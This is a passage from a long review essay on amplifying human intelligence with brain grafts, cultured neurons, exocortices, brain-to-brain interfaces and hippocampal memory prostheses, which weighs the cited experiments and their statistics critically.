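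Energy is the clearest example of changed conditions. A human brain uses about 20 watts, a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was hard to supply when food was scarce. A brain 10 per cent larger would need about 2 more watts, or roughly 40 kilocalories a day, less than half a banana. A modern person can easily eat that much more, but the graft would still need enough blood vessels to deliver the energy.

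Space is a harder problem. A graft in an adult avoids the limit that the birth canal puts on head size, but the adult skull is closed, so extra volume raises the pressure inside it. Surgical guidelines recommend removing a blood clot of more than 30 cubic centimetres between the skull and the brain. A slowly growing graft would be less dangerous than a sudden bleed, and Benson-Tilsen's 4 cubic centimetres might well fit, but one SD of brain volume, which is 120 cubic centimetres, almost certainly would not.

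Wiring takes up space too, and *Prosthetic connectivity* suggests that evolution should have balanced the benefits of more neurons against those of more long axons. If so, a graft that added only neurons would soon run short of connections to the rest of the brain. Metal wires, which evolution never had, might take up less room than axons. Benson-Tilsen also considers the opposite possibility, that adult brains already have more long-range connections than they use.

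The mice with human glia look like an exception to Algernon's law, because they learned faster without any obvious harm. Mice may have been unable to evolve astrocytes like these. The cells may also have disadvantages that don't show in a laboratory, where mice have unlimited food and no predators. For example, learning fear faster might keep a wild mouse away from food.

### Keeping tissue alive outside the skull

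Tissue outside the body avoids the limit on space, and engineers could supply as much energy as it needed. Benson-Tilsen adds that it could have internal connections that would not fit inside a head. The main advantage for the patient is that doctors could disconnect failing or cancerous tissue without cutting into the brain.

Current equipment can sustain only small cultures. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out access to organoids over the internet, reports that its organoids live for around 100 days in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan et al., 2024). In 2025, the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling the CL1 for about $35,000. The machine houses human neurons on a chip with electrodes and includes the pumps, gases and temperature control they need. The company says it can keep them alive for up to six months.

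Thicker tissue would need blood vessels or an artificial substitute. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem* (Vrselja et al., 2019) describes pumping an oxygen-carrying fluid through the vessels of pig brains, starting four hours after slaughter. Many cells worked again over the next six hours, although the brains showed none of the coordinated electrical activity that accompanies awareness or perception. The experiment suggests that pumps can supply a large brain for hours. Unless cultured tissue lasted a lifetime, the owner of an exocortex would need regular replacements and have to train each one.

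### Neurons that play Pong

DishBrain, the best-known attempt to train neurons in a dish, used a flat culture of about 800,000 mouse or human neurons. Kagan and colleagues connected it to a simplified version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). Electrodes under one region stimulated the cells to indicate the ball's position. Activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

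When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a short, regular signal, and when it missed, they received four seconds of irregular stimulation. The team theorized that neurons tend to change their activity in ways that make their inputs more predictable, so the cultures should come to hit the ball more often. Over 20-minute sessions, the rallies became longer, while cultures without feedback didn't improve. The improvement was small, and the cultures still missed constantly.

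Cortical Labs researchers later compared the cultures with three machine-learning algorithms in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad et al., 2025). The cultures improved more than the algorithms when the algorithms were limited to the number of games a culture could play in a session. This suggests that living tissue can learn from very little practice. It is weaker evidence of how good the tissue could become, because the same kinds of algorithm can master Pong given enough games.

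In early 2026 the company demonstrated a CL1 culture playing the shooting game *Doom*. Trainable software translated the game into stimulation and the neurons' spikes into moves, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement happened in the cells.

Organoids have now produced a stronger result than the flat cultures. In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. Electrical stimulation signalled which way the pole was leaning, and the organoid's spikes pushed the cart left or right. After a poor performance, the system delivered rapid pulses to neurons that an algorithm selected based on which choices had helped before. Organoids trained this way reached the standard for good performance in about 46 per cent of training periods, compared with under 5 per cent when the system chose neurons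 at random. But they lost the skill after 45 minutes of rest.

*Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks necessary for basic learning and memory* (Alam El Din et al., 2025) looked for the biological ingredients of learning in human organoids instead of training them in a skill. The organoids switched on genes involved in memory, and some of their connections changed strength after patterned stimulation. A brain needs these changes to learn, but they also occur during many other kinds of activity.

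### What counts as learning

The title of the DishBrain paper caused an argument, mainly because it used the word "sentience". Balci and colleagues objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023) that better performance at a simple game didn't justify such language. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had used "sentience" to mean responding to sensory input through an adaptive process, and had not claimed that the cells had feelings. On that definition, the disagreement is partly about what the word means.

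For an exocortex, it matters where the learning takes place and how long it lasts. A system can improve because its neurons change their connections, because software learns to interpret the neurons better, or because stimulation temporarily makes some cells more active. The random-stimulation control in the pole experiment rules out the possibility that extra pulses alone caused the improvement. But an algorithm had to choose the organoid's training, and the organoid forgot the task within an hour.

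A stricter experiment would keep all the software unchanged after training and test the tissue a day later. If the skill survived, researchers could block the chemical processes that strengthen synapses and check whether a new organoid still learned. The evidence would be more convincing still if practice at one task helped the tissue learn another. Researchers have not yet demonstrated anything close to general reasoning in a dish, and 800,000 neurons is only one for every 20,000 in the human cortex.

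### Connecting the tissue to a person

No published experiment has linked a person's thinking to cultured brain tissue. This would require one interface in the brain and another in the tissue, and the one with fewer channels would limit the number of connections between them. A culture of a billion neurons connected through Neuralink's N1 would have only 1,024 channels to the brain, so much of its activity might never affect the person.

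A graft inside the skull has the advantage here because it can grow its own synapses. These carry chemical signals in both directions, so the receiving neuron can influence the one that sent the signal. Benson-Tilsen points out that electrodes don't reproduce this feedback, which may be important for learning. Living connectors at both ends might restore some of it, but only between each connector and the tissue it touches, because the long link between the connectors would still be electronic.

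An animal experiment could show whether the cultured tissue is worth using. Researchers could give rats a task too hard for them to do alone, and connect some rats to a living organoid and others to a recording of an organoid's activity. If only the rats with living tissue improved, the organoid would be responding usefully to their brains. Adding a third group, connected to simple software through the same electrodes, would show whether neurons did the job better than a computer.

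## Getting the brain and the added part to work together

The brain and the added part, whether cultured tissue or software, would have to learn to interpret each other's signals before the added part could become part of someone's thinking. Sotala and Valpola expect ordinary learning to achieve most of this, given enough connections and time. Their case depends on the assumptions that the whole cortex runs variations of one algorithm, that neuroscientists understand the cortex's attention mechanism well enough to copy it, and that the cortex can already move information between areas.

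### Does the cortex run one algorithm?

Sotala and Valpola think cortical areas differ mainly in how they have adapted to a particular kind of information. Their main evidence comes from surgery on newborn ferrets (they say kittens) that redirected signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, which then developed visual responses. If each area instead worked on its own principles, engineers would have to understand every one before they could build an exocortex.

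The rewired cortex worked well, but not perfectly. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma and colleagues (2000) found neurons that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles. These neurons were about as selective as those in normal visual cortex, but were arranged in a less orderly way. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner and colleagues (2000) found that the ferrets responded to light on this pathway as something seen, not heard, but couldn't make out stripes as fine as they could through the normal pathway.

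The later paper *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (Jorstad et al., 2023) also fits the idea of variations on one design. It found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all eight areas of human cortex it sampled, in different proportions, though the primary visual cortex also had some specialised cells. Circuits built from the same classes of cell can still do different computations.

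The ferrets' brains were still developing, so they are a poor model for an adult with an exocortex. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) re-examines famous cases in which a brain area seemed to take on a new function after an injury or the loss of a sense. It argues that these areas were mostly strengthening inputs and abilities they already had. On that view, an adult's cortex would learn to use an exocortex most easily if the device's signals resembled those the receiving area already processed.

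If there is only one cortical algorithm, engineers have fewer things to discover. But what they need most is the algorithm itself, and nobody has described it in enough detail to run it on a computer.

### How areas agree on what they are seeing

In 1995, Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed an account of attention called biased competition. Suppose someone sees a dark shape in the garden at dusk that could be a cat or a bag. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to the features of a cat and others to those of a bag, and the two groups suppress each other. If there is a rustling sound, the auditory cortex sends signals that strengthen the response to the cat. As the representation of the cat grows stronger in one area, that area strengthens it in others, until most of the cortex represents the same object.

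*Competitive mechanisms subserve attention in macaque areas V2 and V4* (Reynolds et al., 1999) tested it on single neurons in monkeys. When two objects appeared in the part of the scene that a neuron responds to, its firing rate was close to a weighted average:

R = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the firing rates when each object appears alone, and the weights w₁ and w₂ represent each object's support. Suppose the cat alone would produce 40 spikes a second and the bag alone 10. With equal weights, the neuron fires at 25 spikes a second. If support from elsewhere triples the cat's weight, the rate rises to 32.5.

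An exocortex could take part in thinking by changing these weights. When two interpretations were almost evenly matched, a small change might decide between them. The exocortex wouldn't have to create a whole perception or idea from nothing, which would be far beyond current brain stimulation.

Sotala and Valpola also use the theory to predict what a person would notice. A signal too weak to influence neighbouring areas stays subliminal. If it reaches the neighbours but not the wider network, the person can report it immediately but soon forgets it. Only a signal that spreads across the cortex enters long-term memory. They conclude that an exocortex would integrate with the brain if it followed the same rules and had enough connections for either side to shift the other's activity.

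There is good evidence for biased competition in vision, but much less in abstract reasoning. The connection between biased competition and consciousness is also less settled than Sotala and Valpola suggest. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate Consortium tested two leading theories on 256 people. The workspace theory, which is close to Sotala and Valpola's account, holds that a signal becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. It predicted a burst of frontal activity when an image disappeared, which the researchers mostly didn't find. The rival theory also failed an important prediction.

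Sotala and Valpola also draw on split-brain patients, reasoning that if cutting the connections between the hemispheres makes two minds, adding connections between two brains should make one. *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto et al., 2017) questions whether the cut makes two minds. Two patients could report an object anywhere in their field of view, in words or with either hand, but couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. Critics reply that one hemisphere might pick up cues from the other, such as eye movements. Both sides agree that the patients had lost the ability to combine detailed information from the two hemispheres, and an exocortex would need this ability whether or not it had a mind of its own.

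### Can memories move into an exocortex?

People don't notice when the cortex takes over a memory from the hippocampus. Sotala and Valpola infer that the cortex could pass memories to an exocortex in the same way. They also cite animals that sleep with one hemisphere at a time. The half that slept doesn't remember what happened during that time until both halves have been awake together.

*Engrams and circuits crucial for systems consolidation of a memory* (Kitamura et al., 2017) tracked the cells that stored a fear memory in mice. Cells in the prefrontal cortex joined the memory on the day the mouse learned it, then matured over the following weeks with help from the hippocampus. This suggests that the brain doesn't simply copy a finished memory from one place to another. If human memories form in a similar way, an exocortex would have the best chance of storing experiences that happened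 after it was connected. Older memories might reach it only when the person recalled them.

Sotala and Valpola add that the brain can compensate for a gradual loss of cortex. They cite *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet et al., 2007), which describes a Frenchman who worked as a civil servant and raised a family although fluid had filled most of his skull. However, his IQ was 75, and the fluid may have compressed much of his brain tissue rather than destroying it. The case shows that a brain can cope with slow change, but it is weak evidence that memories and skills can move elsewhere intact.

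### What monkeys can learn to do with a cursor

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, measured how far an adult brain can adapt to an interface within a few hours. Two monkeys moved a cursor using 85 to 91 signals from electrodes in the motor cortex. At any moment each signal is one number, so the activity is a point in a space of about 90 dimensions. The points filled only a small part of that space, because neurons share inputs and influence one another. About ten dimensions captured most of the variation the neurons shared.

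In a simpler case, the firing rates of two neurons always rise and fall together. A monkey could easily control a decoder that added the two rates. If the decoder instead subtracted one rate from the other, the cursor would barely move until the monkey found a way to fire one neuron without the other.

The researchers started each day with a decoder that matched the monkey's natural patterns, then switched to a new one without warning. Some of the new decoders used the same patterns but linked them to different cursor movements, and the monkeys regained good control within a few hundred attempts. Other decoders needed combinations of activity that the neurons didn't normally produce, and the monkeys barely improved with these.

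The two kinds of decoder were equally hard to use at first and required similar changes in individual neurons. When the monkeys returned to the original decoder, they were briefly clumsy after practising with the learnable kind but not after practising with the other, which suggests that they had learned very little from the other kind.

The monkeys may have succeeded by re-aiming. If the activity for reaching left now moves the cursor up, a monkey can think about reaching left whenever it wants the cursor to go up, without producing any new patterns of brain activity. Sakellaridi and colleagues (2019) saw something similar in a paralysed person with electrodes in the parietal cortex, an area more involved in planning than the motor cortex is. The participant could adapt to a changed decoder by aiming somewhere else, but failed when re-aiming would not work.

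More practice can overcome some of these limits. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes a later experiment in which a monkey learned, over about a week and with some coaching, to use a decoder that required activity patterns its motor cortex did not produce at the start. The new patterns appeared as it learned.

The order of the patterns seems harder to change. In a 2025 study, the same group asked monkeys to produce their natural sequences of activity backwards or by a different route. This was "nearly impossible", according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025). Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes more cautiously that such sequences cannot change rapidly, which leaves open whether months of practice could change them.

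An exocortex should therefore start with patterns the brain already produces and do most of the adapting itself. However, Sadtler and colleagues speculate that while combining familiar ideas might use existing patterns, creating a new kind of idea might require new ones. If they are right, the easiest exocortex to integrate would also be the least likely to give someone new ways to think.

These experiments concern the signals a brain can send out. An exocortex would also have to send signals into the brain, and the animals that learned to interpret artificial stimulation took days to months to do so.

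### Does an addition take resources from something else?

After an amputation, a prosthetic hand can use the nerves and brain tissue that once controlled the missing hand. A third arm has no such spare capacity to use. The review *The neural resource allocation problem when enhancing human bodies* examines whether people can learn to use an additional limb without losing some of their existing abilities.

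People born with six working fingers on a hand show that the brain can control extra parts. *Augmented manipulation ability in humans with six-fingered hands* describes two such people. Each extra finger had its own muscles, nerves and area of brain activity, and could move independently. Both people could use one hand for tasks that normally take two, and the researchers found no loss of movement elsewhere. However, their brains had developed with the extra finger from the beginning.

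*Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural body representation* (Kieliba et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which twenty adults spent five days using a robotic thumb, worn beside the little finger and controlled with the toes. They became skilful enough to use it while doing mental arithmetic. Brain scans afterwards showed that the activity patterns for their natural fingers had become less distinct from one another. This change had largely faded in the participants who returned about a week later. The change could be an early sign of competition for neural resources, or it could reflect the new ways the participants had been moving their fingers.

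A five-day study can't show what happens after years of daily use. Pioneer Works' *The Invisible Hand* raises the case of a factory worker who wears an extra arm for ten hours a day, six days a week. That worker's sense of their own body might not return to normal so easily. The review *Impact of supplementary sensory feedback on the control and embodiment* also calls for longer experiments. It suggests that an extra limb may disrupt the brain less if the brain comes to treat it as part of the body gradually.

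Learning something new doesn't always damage an old skill. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that after learning a new cursor task, the brain used different activity for a familiar one. This activity was better suited to the new task, but performance on the familiar task didn't suffer. The same neurons can apparently support both skills, at least when there are only two.

Attention may limit an exocortex more than brain tissue does. Sotala and Valpola say that a normal brain has only one conscious train of thought at a time. An exocortex that often captured attention would therefore displace other thoughts, and its suggestions would have to be better than the thoughts they replaced.

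### How many connections are enough?

The figures that people quote differ greatly in quality.

| What the figure describes | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Axons between the two hemispheres | 200–250 million | Measured by counting samples and scaling up |
| Links needed to merge two minds | At least millions | Sotala and Valpola's guess, by analogy with the hemispheres |
| Links needed for a major effect on problem-solving | More than 1 million | Benson-Tilsen's guess |
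| Links that might matter between areas with almost no connection | Tens of thousands | Benson-Tilsen's speculation |
| Links on current implants | Under 10,000 | Benson-Tilsen's figure, consistent with published designs |

*Fiber composition of the human corpus callosum* (Aboitiz et al., 1992) is one source for the first row. The researchers counted axons under a microscope in samples from 20 brains and estimated that the corpus callosum contains about 200 million. The count is sound, but it doesn't establish how many connections a mind needs.

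Surgery that spares part of the callosum is more informative. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander et al., 2025) found that brain activity stayed normally coordinated across the hemispheres when surgeons left about a centimetre at the back. The callosum is about seven centimetres long, so if its axons are evenly spread, roughly 30 million remained. This kind of coordination, at least, evidently doesn't require the whole bundle. But 30 million is still about 30,000 times the number of electrodes on Neuralink's N1, and the brain had been using these connections since childhood.

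Benson-Tilsen guesses that adding wiring within a single brain would take a million connections. He thinks a link between two people might need a couple of orders of magnitude fewer, or around ten thousand. He considers that close enough to current hardware to be worth trying, though he doubts it would make anyone much better at philosophy.

His lower figure of tens of thousands comes from *Prosthetic connectivity* and applies to connecting areas that have little or no direct contact. For example, signals from the prefrontal cortex might go to the visual cortex, which could then apply its pattern recognition to the person's own thoughts. Even a small number of links would be a large change from almost none. But the visual cortex might find nothing in those signals that the rest of the brain couldn't already use.

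More connections might not help at all. Benson-Tilsen considers the possibility that neurons are already computing about as much as they can, or that people have all the wiring they need but haven't learned the best ways to think. He answers the second suggestion by pointing out that some of the variation in intelligence is heritable, so brain hardware must matter. That is a good reason to think some physical feature limits intelligence, but it doesn't show that the feature is long-range connections.

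Damage also grows with the number of electrodes. Benson-Tilsen worries that inserting millions of them might destroy 0.1 per cent of cortical neurons, or about 16 million cells. That would be 16 cells per electrode in a million-electrode implant.

### When one brain is linked to another

Linking two brains tests integration without the need to program an artificial cortex, because each brain already has a working one. The links tested so far have been extremely slow.

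Pais-Vieira and colleagues (2013), in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*, connected pairs of rats. One rat saw which of two levers would give a reward and pressed it. Software turned the activity of its motor cortex into pulses for the second rat's motor cortex, and the second rat had to choose the matching lever without seeing the cue. It was right at best about 70 per cent of the time. For two equally likely options and an accuracy of p, the information in each choice is

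I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 70 per cent, this gives only 0.12 bits. Guessing gives zero and perfect accuracy gives one.

*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau et al., 2014) describes sending the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. The sender imagined moving their hands or feet to signal ones and zeros, while a cap on their scalp recorded their brain activity. In France, magnetic pulses made the receiver see a flash of light for a one and nothing for a zero. The link carried only about 2 bits a minute. The receiver had to notice each flash and wait for the letters to be decoded, rather than experiencing the words as thoughts.

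*BrainNet* (2019) connected three people's brains. Two senders could see a whole puzzle based on the video game Tetris, and each sent a yes-or-no signal about whether to turn a falling block. The receiver couldn't see where the block had to fit, but made the correct decision about 81 per cent of the time, equivalent to about 0.3 bits of information per decision. When the researchers made one sender unreliable, receivers learned to give more weight to the other. A brain connected to an exocortex would similarly have to learn how far to trust each source.

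Some links between brains involve no cooperation. In *Non-Invasive Brain-to-Brain Interface (BBI)*, a computer detected a person's intention with about 94 per cent accuracy, then made a rat move by applying ultrasound to its motor cortex. In *Manipulation of Rat Movement via Nigrostriatal Stimulation*, people steered rats by stimulating a brain pathway that makes the animals turn. Neither the people nor the rats needed training, because the rats didn't have to learn what the signal meant. These systems control an animal's body, and an exocortex that worked the same way would be a serious failure.

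In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, two monkeys watched the same virtual arm, and a computer gave each of them half the control over its movements. Using at least 550 recorded neurons between them, they could bring the arm to a target. Their brains coordinated through what the monkeys saw on the screen, with no signals passing from one brain to the other.

The richest known connection between two human brains occurs naturally in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006 who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that pass most sensory signals to the cortex. Their family and journalists report that each twin can see some of what the other sees, feel when someone touches the other, and move some of the other's limbs. The twins say they can also share thoughts without speaking. Most of the evidence comes from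 interviews, films and informal tests, so the claims about sight and touch are easier to believe than those about thoughts, since the apparent sharing of thoughts could partly reflect a lifetime spent together.

The twins have different personalities and sometimes disagree, so a large natural connection hasn't produced the single mind that Sotala and Valpola would expect. This might be because the bridge has too few axons, or because it joins the thalami and not the cortex. There is also no good evidence that the connection has made either twin more intelligent. If it does carry thoughts, sharing them isn't enough to produce a superior mind. The twins' brains also had all of childhood to adapt, which the brain of an adult with an exocortex would not.

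### Starting with a few links

*Prosthetic connectivity* recommends activating only a few new connections at a time, so that the brain can adapt and researchers can notice problems while they are still small. Before activating any, researchers would need weeks of recordings to learn the person's natural brain activity patterns, along with repeated tests of memory, attention and mood. During this period, they could also test whether the exocortex can predict the brain's next activity from the signals it receives. If it can't, there would be little reason to let it send signals back.

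The earliest signals should be weak and carry information that researchers can check, such as which of two pictures is about to appear. The meaning of each signal should then stay fixed for weeks. *Emergence of a stable cortical map for neuroprosthetic control* (Ganguly and Carmena, 2009) found that monkeys using a constant decoder and the same neurons formed a stable skill they could recall from day to day. If the exocortex kept changing its code while the brain was learning it, the two might keep adjusting to each other without settling.

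Benson-Tilsen also wonders whether a stimulating electrode could detect that no neurons were using its signal. Engineers could then change that electrode's signal and leave the useful electrodes alone. Sotala and Valpola's estimate of months or years seems reasonable for the early stages, but the total time depends on how quickly the brain can accept new links. Starting from 100 links, doubling the number every month would pass a million in 14 months, while adding 1,000 a month would take 83 years. No experiment shows which of these rates an adult brain could keep up with.

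Seizures, unwanted movements or thoughts that feel forced would be clear reasons to stop. Researchers would find it harder to tell whether the brain had learned to ignore the exocortex. Sotala and Valpola expect that having an exocortex do some of a person's thinking "would not feel like anything in particular", so the person's impressions would be little help. Researchers would have to switch the device on and off without telling the person and check whether performance changed. If the person improved only while concentrating on the signals, they would be using the device as a tool.

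Performance with the device switched off needs equal attention. A person who did worse without it than before the operation might have lost resources to the exocortex or moved memories and skills into it. Sotala and Valpola would count the second as success, but either change would leave the person worse off if the hardware failed. Testing the person for short periods without the device after every increase in the number of links would reveal the loss while the brain could still relearn what it had lost.

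## Choosing which abilities to extend and testing the gain

Once a brain and a device can exchange signals, designers have to decide which ability the device should extend. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* distinguishes plug-ins, such as extra working memory, a store of knowledge and raw calculation, from upgrades to the core. The commenter expects plug-ins to be easiest, while better critical thinking or quicker comprehension would require changing the core. But paper, search engines and calculators already provide the plug-in abilities without surgery.

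### Memory, working memory and calculation

An implant could improve memory by stimulating the hippocampus or the cortex while a person is learning something, so that the brain stores it more reliably. The implant trials described below all work this way. A more ambitious device would store the information itself, outside the brain's own memory. It would have to detect what the person was trying to recall, find it, and write it back into the brain in a form the person could understand. Nobody yet knows how to write even a simple fact into a brain.

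Working memory holds a small amount of information, such as a phone number or the steps of an argument, while a person uses it. Most people can hold about four unrelated items. A device might increase this capacity by improving coordination between the frontal and parietal areas that maintain the items, or by recording the brain activity that represents an item and replaying it before it fades. A notepad holds far more, but the person has to read the items back a few at a time. An implant would be more useful than a notepad only if the extra items were as available to thought as the original four.

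The case for a built-in calculator is weaker. To multiply two four-digit numbers, a person would have to send the computer eight digits of about 3.3 bits each, which takes nearly three seconds at Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second. Absorbing the answer takes about as long, while the computer does the multiplication in well under a millionth of a second. An implant might save a few seconds compared with a pocket calculator, but it wouldn't help the person decide what to calculate.

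Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in fast interaction. In *Prosthetic connectivity* he imagines someone watching a screen and using an implant to adjust a calculation, such as by changing a probability distribution or inverting a matrix. This might make some reasoning practical that is now too laborious. However, people with implants have so far controlled a cursor only slightly faster than people using a mouse, so the gain in speed may be small.

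### Suggestions from an AI model

An AI model could send suggestions through an implant in words, which the person would have to interpret like a message on a phone. A more closely connected model would work directly on neural signals. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a model that records activity from some neurons, learns to predict it up to about five seconds ahead, and sends the predictions to other neurons. The model could be very large and take over whatever was easy for it to learn. He compares the effect to a more powerful cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

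He doubts that computer-based designs would greatly increase anyone's ability to solve difficult philosophical problems. Engineers have to choose how the computer transforms signals between reading and writing them, and nobody knows which transformations would help a mind think. A calculator has a clear job because its inputs and outputs are numbers, but nobody can say what the output should be when the input is the activity of 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex.

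Machine learning removes the need to program the transformation by hand, but training a model still requires a target. The brain's own future activity is one easily measured target, though giving the brain an early copy of what it was about to do anyway may be of little use. A better target would be whether the person solves a hard problem. But if each problem takes ten minutes, six hours of work yields only 36 results, each providing at most one bit of information, and a large neural network can't learn much from so little data.

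Benson-Tilsen mentions a suggestion Milan Cvitkovic made to him that would spare engineers from having to know the right transformation of the brain's signals. The computer would run the signals through a wide variety of complex functions, and the brain would learn to use whichever outputs helped. However, the brain would have to find a few useful signals among many useless ones.

Language models largely avoid the problem because they work on text, and people have written down a vast amount of useful reasoning. No comparable record of neural activity exists. An AI model in an implant would therefore probably start by sending words, which a screen can already show.

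### New links within one brain

Prosthetic connectivity adds artificial links between distant areas of one brain. Electrodes in one area detect spikes, a wire or radio signal carries them to the other area, and electrodes there stimulate the neurons. No computer transforms the signals along the way, and nobody has to decide how to process them, because the neurons at each end can learn what to do with them.

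Some of these links would add to the brain's existing long-distance wiring. Benson-Tilsen's more unusual examples join areas with little or no direct connection, so that an ability that evolved for one purpose can serve another. For example, a link from the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and abstract thought, to the visual cortex might give a person "direct insight" into their own thinking by applying visual pattern recognition to their thoughts. With links in both directions, the two areas could also adapt to each other, which is much harder when a person looks at their own brain activity on a screen.

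Stimulating the visual cortex makes people see spots of light, so the person might at first see only flickering when they thought about something. The flickering could also interfere with ordinary sight.

Another of Benson-Tilsen's examples uses the motor cortex or cerebellum, which learn long sequences of smaller actions, as in playing a piano piece. If linked to the prefrontal cortex, they might learn to assemble thoughts from many parts that are useless until all are in place. Reaching the cerebellum would require deeper and riskier surgery.

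He also imagines saving and reloading a mental state. Someone working on a difficult idea would press a record button, and electrodes in the association cortex, which combines information from many other brain areas, would record its activity. Later the person would press a playback button, and the device would stimulate the same places in the same pattern. This might bring back parts of the thought that neither memory nor notes had preserved.

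*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes recording patterns of hippocampal activity in some rats and delivering them as stimulation to others. The recipients did better on a memory task when they had to remember information over unfamiliar delays. A recorded pattern can therefore be useful even in a different brain, at least for a simple task.

A complex human thought would be much harder to capture. If 10,000 electrodes each recorded one neuron, they would sample about one in every 1.6 million cortical neurons. The pattern's meaning might also change between recording and playback, as the smell patterns in mice did within a month. Even a successful replay might add little to ordinary remembering.

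### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

Nobody has tried these links in a person, but several trials have used implanted electrodes to improve memory. One approach, a hippocampal memory prosthesis, records from some neurons, calculates a pattern and uses it to stimulate others. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* contrasts this with ordinary deep brain stimulation, which typically delivers a fixed pattern.

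The prosthesis imitates one step in forming a memory, in which neurons in a part of the hippocampus called CA3 send signals to neurons in another part, CA1. For each CA1 neuron, a model adds up the effects of recent CA3 spikes. In simplified form:

u(t) = k₀ + Σᵢ Σ_τ kᵢ(τ) xᵢ(t − τ)

Here xᵢ(t − τ) is 1 if CA3 neuron i fired a time τ ago and 0 if it didn't, kᵢ(τ) is how strongly such a spike affects the CA1 neuron, and k₀ is a baseline. The model predicts a spike if u crosses a threshold. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics* reviews the full models, which also include noise, the CA1 neuron's own recent firing and interactions between spikes.

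Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested the approach in people. The eight participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds*, 2018). The researchers recorded each patient's brain activity during a memory task, built a model from the trials the patient got right, and used it to stimulate the hippocampus while the patient did the task again.

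In one test, patients saw a simple image and picked it out of four or five after a short delay. Stimulation improved their performance by 37 per cent. In another, they saw distinctive photographs and had to recognise them up to 75 minutes later, and the improvement was 35 per cent. Both figures are relative, so a patient who would normally recognise 60 out of 100 photographs would recognise 81 with stimulation. The patients were looking at the pictures during stimulation, so the prosthesis strengthened memories that were already forming. It didn't supply them from outside, although Hampson described the result as writing in the brain's own memory code.

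Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact*, analysed 25 epilepsy patients from the same pool. They tested stimulation designed to help memory against no stimulation and against a control pattern that was either random or meant for a different kind of picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures that patients later recognised.

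| Patients | Helpful pattern | No stimulation | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury (11) | 81.1 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Repeated mild or moderate injury (7) | 75.4 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| Serious head injury (7) | 80.5 | 70.6 | 60.2 |

The researchers scored the memory tests before they learned the patients' medical histories, which reduces the risk of bias. The relative gain over no stimulation was between 14 and 16 per cent in all three groups, although the researchers concluded that stimulation helped people with head injuries more than the others. They left out pictures of buildings because one of the two models always made performance worse on these. The choice of pictures may explain that failure, but leaving out the buildings makes the stimulation look better than it was.

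*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall of stimulus features* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attempt to strengthen memories of particular kinds of picture. Each of 14 epilepsy patients received fixed stimulation patterns for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. Matching stimulation significantly improved memory in nine of the 67 combinations of patient and category, and worsened it in five. When all categories were combined, three patients improved and four got worse.

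Most of the gains came from six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of them improved in at least one category, but none of the four patients with intact memory who received the same kind of stimulation did. This is discouraging for augmentation, though far from conclusive. Each patient had only about seven matching trials per category, and Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power at about 10 per cent, so each comparison would usually miss a real effect.

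The same collaboration ran all three studies, and 12 of the 14 patients in the 2024 study were also in the 2022 one, so these results are not independent replications. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes current memory prostheses as "still largely exploratory", which seems fair.

### Stimulating when memory is about to fail

Another approach is to detect when the brain is storing information badly and stimulate it then, without trying to copy a memory pattern. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*. Their 25 participants, also epilepsy patients, studied lists of 12 nouns, did some arithmetic, and then recalled as many words as they could.

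After at least three sessions without stimulation, the researchers trained a program to estimate, from each patient's brain activity, the chance that the patient would later recall the word being studied. In the next sessions, the system stimulated the brain for half a second whenever this estimate fell below 50 per cent. The program was only modestly accurate. Given one word that a patient later recalled and one that they forgot, it would rate the recalled word higher 61 per cent of the time.

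Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the probability of recalling a word by 15 per cent in relative terms. These patients recalled about 26 per cent of the words in sessions without stimulation, so if the improvement applied to every word, they would recall about 3.6 words from a list of 12 instead of 3.1. Stimulating other areas didn't help.

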